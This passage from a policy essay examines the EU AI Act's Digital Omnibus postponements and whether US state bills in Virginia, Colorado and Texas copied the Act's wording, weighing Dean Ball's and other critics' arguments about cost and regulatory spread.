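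The Act was more useful after the incident. OpenAI told the AI Office about it, and both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, but she did not name the companies. A court could also order a company to produce documents, but only after somebody had sued.

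These powers are compatible with most of what Thierer wanted, because a company can release a model first and answer questions later. Someone who prefers remedies after the fact also has good reason to support a reporting duty, since those remedies depend on information. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

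### Delayed products and the wrong law

In the Washington Examiner's *When rare bipartisanship threatens US tech leadership* (June 2026), Mercatus research fellow Satya Marar and intern Andrew Liu criticize an American bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, as too similar to the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. They say that Apple Intelligence, automatic translation for AirPods and Google's AI search summaries arrived in Europe up to a year late because of the European law. The delays are evidence that some European regulation postpones AI products, but not that the AI Act does.

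Marar and Liu also cite a survey in which almost 60% of British and EU developers reported launch delays and over a third reported downgrading or cutting features to comply with regulation. The survey estimates a small technology firm's loss at roughly $109,000 to $375,000 a year. Marar and Liu do not name the survey or its sponsor, or describe how respondents were chosen or losses calculated. These details matter because a trade association that surveys its own members, for example, may get responses mainly from the unhappy ones.

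The survey is also a poor fit for their argument. The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms, so a small developer that cut features "to comply" was probably complying with another law or a platform's rules. The Act also doesn't apply in Britain, though it may affect British firms that sell in the EU. Without answers broken down by country and law, it is impossible to tell from the figures which rule caused the delays.

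Silicon Continent gives an example that does involve the AI Act. An American entrepreneur with a tutoring tool that adapts to each child told the essay's author that he would stay out of Europe because such a product would soon be illegal there. He overstated the law. The tool would be classed as high-risk, so he could sell it once he met the Act's requirements, and the Act bans only one of its features, inferring pupils' emotions. But a founder who misreads the law, or can't afford legal advice, still stays away, and European pupils don't get the tool.

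The essay also compares the number of large foundation models produced in 2024, when the United States produced 40, China 15 and the EU three. This gap predates the Act's duties for such models, which began in August 2025.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, dates the political agreement to 7 May 2026 and the law's entry into force to 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. The law postponed several deadlines.

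| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where firms test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

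For some products, the postponement amounts to an exemption. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline unless its design later changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling a résumé screener to private employers in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without ever meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The original Act already exempted earlier systems, but the later deadline extends the exemption to products released during the additional 16 months.

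The Omnibus also eased some duties permanently. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. All small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies can now use a simpler quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the smallest firms. Simplified documentation is available to somewhat larger companies as well. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Machinery moved out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

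Legislators kept the list of high-risk uses and the core duties that apply to them, including the conformity assessment before sale. A provider that exempts its own listed system must still register it, though with less information. Legislators did not change the articles that set the computing threshold and the duties for general-purpose models.

Some of the Omnibus's additions make the law stricter. One bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that can readily do it and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and the Council justify it by the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption. Although it is a ban, it responds to a demonstrated harm, much as Thierer recommends.

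The AI Office also gained sole authority over most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

### Concession or delay

Critics of the Act can find support in the second recital of the Omnibus (recitals are the numbered reasons that precede a law's articles), where legislators admit to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Legislators had also heard similar criticism from prominent Europeans. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, asked for the high-risk phase to be suspended until its drawbacks were better understood, and wanted regulators to judge models by "demonstrated risks". Mazzini said it would have been better to close specific legal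 gaps than to bet on "one big throw", which is close to what the Mercatus scholars had recommended.

The official explanation, however, is that the burden arose because technical standards and national authorities were late. A standard turns a vague requirement, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into tests that a company can run, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the requirement. Without standards, the résumé vendor would have to guess in August 2026 what an inspector would accept, and might have to redo the work when the standards appeared. The legislators say that these delays risked raising costs significantly and meant that the original date was no longer justified.

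The history of the proposal supports this explanation. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission first wanted the high-risk duties to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates. They did not shorten the list of high-risk uses or replace the checks before sale with liability after it, as they could have done if they had come to share the critics' view of the duties themselves.

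Most of the relief companies received in 2026 was extra time, but late standards do not explain every change. The weaker rule on staff training, the relief for small firms and the narrower definition of a safety component will remain after the standards arrive. For the training rule, legislators cite evidence that the old duty burdened smaller enterprises in particular, which was one of Thierer's complaints in 2022. Europe accepted part of the critics' argument about cost, especially for small firms, but not their principle of permissionless innovation.

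The fixed dates also carry a risk. If the standards are still missing in December 2027 and legislators have not agreed to another postponement, the duties will apply anyway, and vendors will face the same uncertainty that led to the first one.

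## Warnings that American states were copying the Act, 2024–2026

In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that Europe had regulated AI too early and that the Trump administration would not follow. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at Mercatus, replied the same week in his essay *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America* that American states were already following Europe. The essay appeared in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and his Mercatus Center profile lists it as expert commentary.

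### What the bills would regulate

Ball was writing about state bills against "algorithmic discrimination", which occurs when an AI system unlawfully treats people worse because of a trait such as race, sex or age. Businesses that used AI as a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision" would have to write a risk management plan, plus an impact assessment for each covered use. Developers would also have to write a risk management plan and give their customers the information they needed for their own documents.

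Colorado passed the first of these laws, SB 24-205, in May 2024. Ball listed ten other states that were considering similar laws: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Nebraska, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia. He was premature in saying that more than a dozen states "are implementing" such laws, since only Colorado had one and it had not taken effect. But he did not exaggerate the interest in them, as Pluribus News named at least 14 states besides Virginia where legislators introduced such bills that year.

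A consequential decision is one that affects a person's access to a job, or the access to or price of a loan, insurance, schooling or another important service. "Substantial factor" is harder to define. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software applies only where the software in effect makes the final decision. Critics complained that employers could avoid the law with a cursory human review, so supporters of the new bills wanted a broader test. Ball said "we have very little idea" whether that test would cover an employer who uses ChatGPT to filter résumés, or one whose job advertisement a social media platform happens to show mostly to young people. Colorado's task force reported in January 2025 that there was "firm disagreement" over the definition.

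Virginia's bill, HB 2094, used a narrow test for whether AI was a substantial factor in a decision. The AI's output had to be the "principal basis" for the decision, which meant that no person had reviewed it or given it meaningful consideration. The bill's text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025). WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025), a law firm's briefing, singles out the "principal basis" wording in its comparison with Colorado's law.

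Virginia's HB 2094 could have applied if résumé-screening software hid the applications it rejected and a recruiter read only the rest, because no human would have reviewed the rejections. If the recruiter considered every application alongside its score, the bill probably would not have applied, even if biased scores swayed her. Ball's worry about vague, broad definitions therefore fits Colorado's law better than Virginia's bill. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, some consumer groups instead opposed HB 2094 because they thought its flaws made it "almost meaningless in practice".

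### Matching clauses

Ball's best evidence is that HB 2094 exempts the same four kinds of system that the AI Act exempts from its high-risk tier, and lists them in the same order.

| Purpose of the system | AI Act | Virginia HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | "a narrow procedural task" | "a narrow procedural task" |
| Improvement | "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" |
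| Finding patterns in decisions | Exempt if the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Exempt without that condition |
| Preparation | "a preparatory task to an assessment" for a use on the Act's list | "a preparatory task to an assessment" for a consequential decision |

Two drafters would not produce such similar wording by chance, so whoever wrote the Virginia clause must have worked from the Act or from a document that repeated its words, such as another state's bill.

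However, the Virginia drafters copied the clause without its safeguards, which would have made their law weaker than the European one. The Act denies the exemptions to systems that profile people, and it requires a provider that claims one to document and register that decision. HB 2094 attached neither condition to its four exemptions. A vendor in Virginia could have argued that sorting applications is only a "preparatory task" and avoided the law altogether.

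The two impact assessments resemble each other less. The Act's assessment covers how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it may do, who will oversee it and what happens if the harm occurs. Virginia's covered the system's purpose and benefits, any risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, the data, the performance measures, disclosure to consumers and later monitoring. Almost any assessment of a risky product would state the product's purpose, list its risks and explain how it will be overseen. HB 2094 was narrower than the Act because it addressed only discrimination rather than harm to any fundamental right.

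Virginia would have required the assessment from more businesses than the EU Act does. Ball's summary implies that every deployer of a high-risk system in Europe must write one, but the duty applies only to public bodies and some private firms. An ordinary private employer in the EU can use a hiring tool without an assessment, while Virginia would have required one from every employer with a covered tool.

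HB 2094 also drew on American sources. It presumed that companies complied if they followed the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or a comparable international standard. Unlike the Act, it did not require a conformity assessment before sale. The R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer went after Mercatus, calls the state measures "copycat bills" but says that they "meld elements" of the AI Act and of Biden administration policy. This is more accurate than Ball's conclusion that it is "a fact" that the bills import major parts of the Act, although he also mentions the Biden-era documents.

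HB 2094, the AI Act and a 2025 Texas law all define an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had already adopted nearly the same definition in 2023, so the shared wording is poor evidence that state legislators copied the EU.

### The Future of Privacy Forum

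Ball traced the bills to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank that convened a working group of state lawmakers on AI. He wrote that its role was in many ways to "facilitate the export of European technology regulation". He said that nearly every legislator on the group's steering committee had introduced such a bill, that the bills often shared identical language, and that FPF staff had written supportive articles. He conceded that nobody could say who "led" the drafting, and he did not claim that the technology companies that fund FPF supported the bills.

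The lawmakers did coordinate. Members of the group wrote in an open letter published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that they were "working together on legislation for 2025" and would release draft models. The Future of Privacy Forum stated in a report on state bills that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Ball's point about the steering committee is less well supported. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) names ten state legislators on the committee, and only five come from Colorado or the states on his list. Others on the committee may have introduced bills that he did not list.

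FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, replied on 25 February 2025 that the organisation "does not work to import European-style regulation into US states". He said that lawmakers set the agenda and that FPF had no part in the Texas bill, whose sponsor had worked with a conservative think tank. FPF then withdrew from the working group. The matching clauses prove that wording from the Act reached Virginia, but they don't show who brought it there. Legislators who meet regularly can borrow from each other without the host's help, so his denial is compatible with the clauses.

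Ball is describing the de jure Brussels effect, not the market mechanism at the centre of Anu Bradford's theory. Lawmakers and policy professionals can copy a text before any company has changed a product. The timing supports him, since Colorado passed its law before the AI Act entered into force, and the Act's main high-risk duties have still not begun. Such copying is also easier to stop, because it lasts only as long as legislators want the text.

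### Are the bills worth their cost?

Ball thought the bills would cost more than they were worth. To estimate the cost, he applied CEPS's 17% figure to "any corporate spending on AI", although it covers only high-risk systems. If a company spends $1 million on AI and a tenth of that goes to high-risk systems, the 17% rate adds $17,000, not $170,000. Ball also gave a more typical cost of 5–15% of AI spending, but he may have confused this with the European Commission's estimate that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk.

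He had better arguments than the percentage. CEPS made its estimate before ChatGPT, when most AI systems had one purpose, and a chatbot that employees use for many tasks could bring many more businesses under the law. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted his complaint that developers change large language models "almost monthly", so the first Texas bill would have companies constantly rewriting their compliance documents. HB 2094 partly met this objection by requiring developers to update their disclosures only after certain kinds of change, and giving them 90 days to do so.

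A state law could also cost more than the Act because of the number of deployers. Suppose a vendor sells its hiring tool to 1,000 private employers. In Europe the vendor prepares one technical file, and the employers generally write no impact assessments. If Virginia's bill covered all 1,000 uses and each assessment cost $2,000, the employers would spend $2 million in total, on top of the vendor's costs.

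Ball's evidence on benefits is thinner. He cites a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by flawed facial recognition, and notes that prosecutors dropped the charges in every case. The eight known cases are a minimum, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many arrests followed a facial recognition match and how many of those were wrong. Ball admits that he knows of no study comparing such arrests with those made without AI, and only bets that the software does better. The example also has little to do with Virginia's bill, which excluded government bodies and did not list arrests among consequential decisions.

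A false arrest is unusually easy to notice because the person arrested knows about it and has every reason to prove the mistake. Applicants rejected by a biased screener seldom find out, so a low count of false arrests is poor evidence that hidden harms are rare. This is the main argument for checking systems beforehand, and Ball's other example supports it. He describes a hospital system that recommended less care for black patients because it had learned from records in which hospitals spent less on them. Finding the bias took a comparison across many patients, because no patient could have seen it from her own treatment.

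Ball calls the hospital system badly designed but doubts that it justifies "the imposition of the AI Act on the American economy". He argues that developers find many such faults in testing, and that civil rights and consumer law can deal with the rest. That depends on someone comparing the system's results for different groups. A narrower law could require a test for unequal results without the other paperwork, which would address much of his objection about cost.

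### What became of the bills

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025. He called the bill a "burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework", according to StateScoop. The House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy (2025).

In Texas, the sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, replaced his first bill with an overhauled version in March 2025 after criticism from business and free-market groups, Pluribus News reports. The result, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it states that unequal results alone do not prove intent. A vendor whose hiring software passes 30% of men and 18% of equally qualified women would not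 violate the law on those figures alone, though federal employment law would still apply. Capriglione told the IAPP that Colorado regulated high-risk uses while Texas aimed at harm from misuse.

The Texas law rejects the Act's central method, which is to impose duties on companies before anyone shows harm, but it keeps some European wording. Its ban on social scoring by government bodies closely follows the Act's, including the test of "detrimental or unfavorable treatment" in an unrelated social context.

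Colorado came closest to fulfilling Ball's warning, but its first law, SB 24-205, never took effect. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, and the AI company xAI sued in April to stop it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which the Senate had passed by 34 votes to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

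Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027. It drops the requirements for risk management plans and impact assessments. Vendors must tell employers what a tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it fails. Employers must give notice that they use the tool and explain its role within 30 days of a rejection. They must also let the applicant correct wrong data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. A rejected woman would learn that software had played a part, which is the first thing she needs for a discrimination claim, but she would still not have the pass rates for men and women.

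Colorado's new law replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influence", which means the output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The law no longer covers advertising, which settles Ball's question about job advertisements. It does cover tools that rank or score applicants, which settles his question about filtering résumés. How much influence is enough is still disputed. The state attorney general's office asked for comments on a low and a high threshold, according to the Taiwanese report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft still goes beyond the statute, and complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs.

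California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making, and that a business must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person. The rules are part of the state's privacy law and are closer to the GDPR's limits on purely automated decisions than to the AI Act. In Connecticut, another state on Ball's list, a discrimination bill failed again in 2025. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that a different Connecticut law, which took effect in October 2026, requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs.

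Ball predicted that "within a year or two" AI would be the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history, unless there was "some kind of major course correction". Twenty-two months later, Virginia, Texas and Colorado had rejected or replaced the measures he warned about. That counts as the course correction, so his forecast was not strictly wrong, and critics like Ball may have helped bring it about. But he had also written that the Brussels effect "seems to be winning", and it did not prevail on these bills.

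### Laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws regulate the model's developer, as the Act's general-purpose chapter does, while the discrimination bills regulated uses such as hiring. The resemblance is weak evidence that the states copied the Act, because legislators worried about the same models would regulate developers even without its example.

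California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the Act's threshold for systemic risk and matches the number in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which suggests an American source. Illinois requires an independent audit every year, according to 葉, so on that point it is stricter than the Act's high-risk tier, in which most providers assess themselves. Ball's evidence for copying was a set of matching clauses in bills on discrimination, and it does not extend to these laws.

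### The Act's influence elsewhere

Other countries have copied little of the Act. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, named Peru as the exception and found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but as a member of the European Economic Area it takes on much EU law anyway. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland have chosen lighter rules.

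Like the American bills, South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, borrows only partly from the EU Act. According to Bologa, it uses the European vocabulary of risk and transparency but requires only a risk review from developers of "high-impact" systems, with no mandatory outside audit. Its fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), while the EU Act's can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

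Bologa offers several explanations, including the Act's complexity and the high costs it imposes before a product is released. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that the United States would copy the Act's text, and the record so far fits that doubt. It gives less support to their tentative expectation that parts of the Act would spread through legislation elsewhere. The market form of the Brussels effect has hardly been tested. Bologa notes that large technology companies could still decide to build a single version of their products to European specifications, and their suppliers would then have to follow. The Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed that decision for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.
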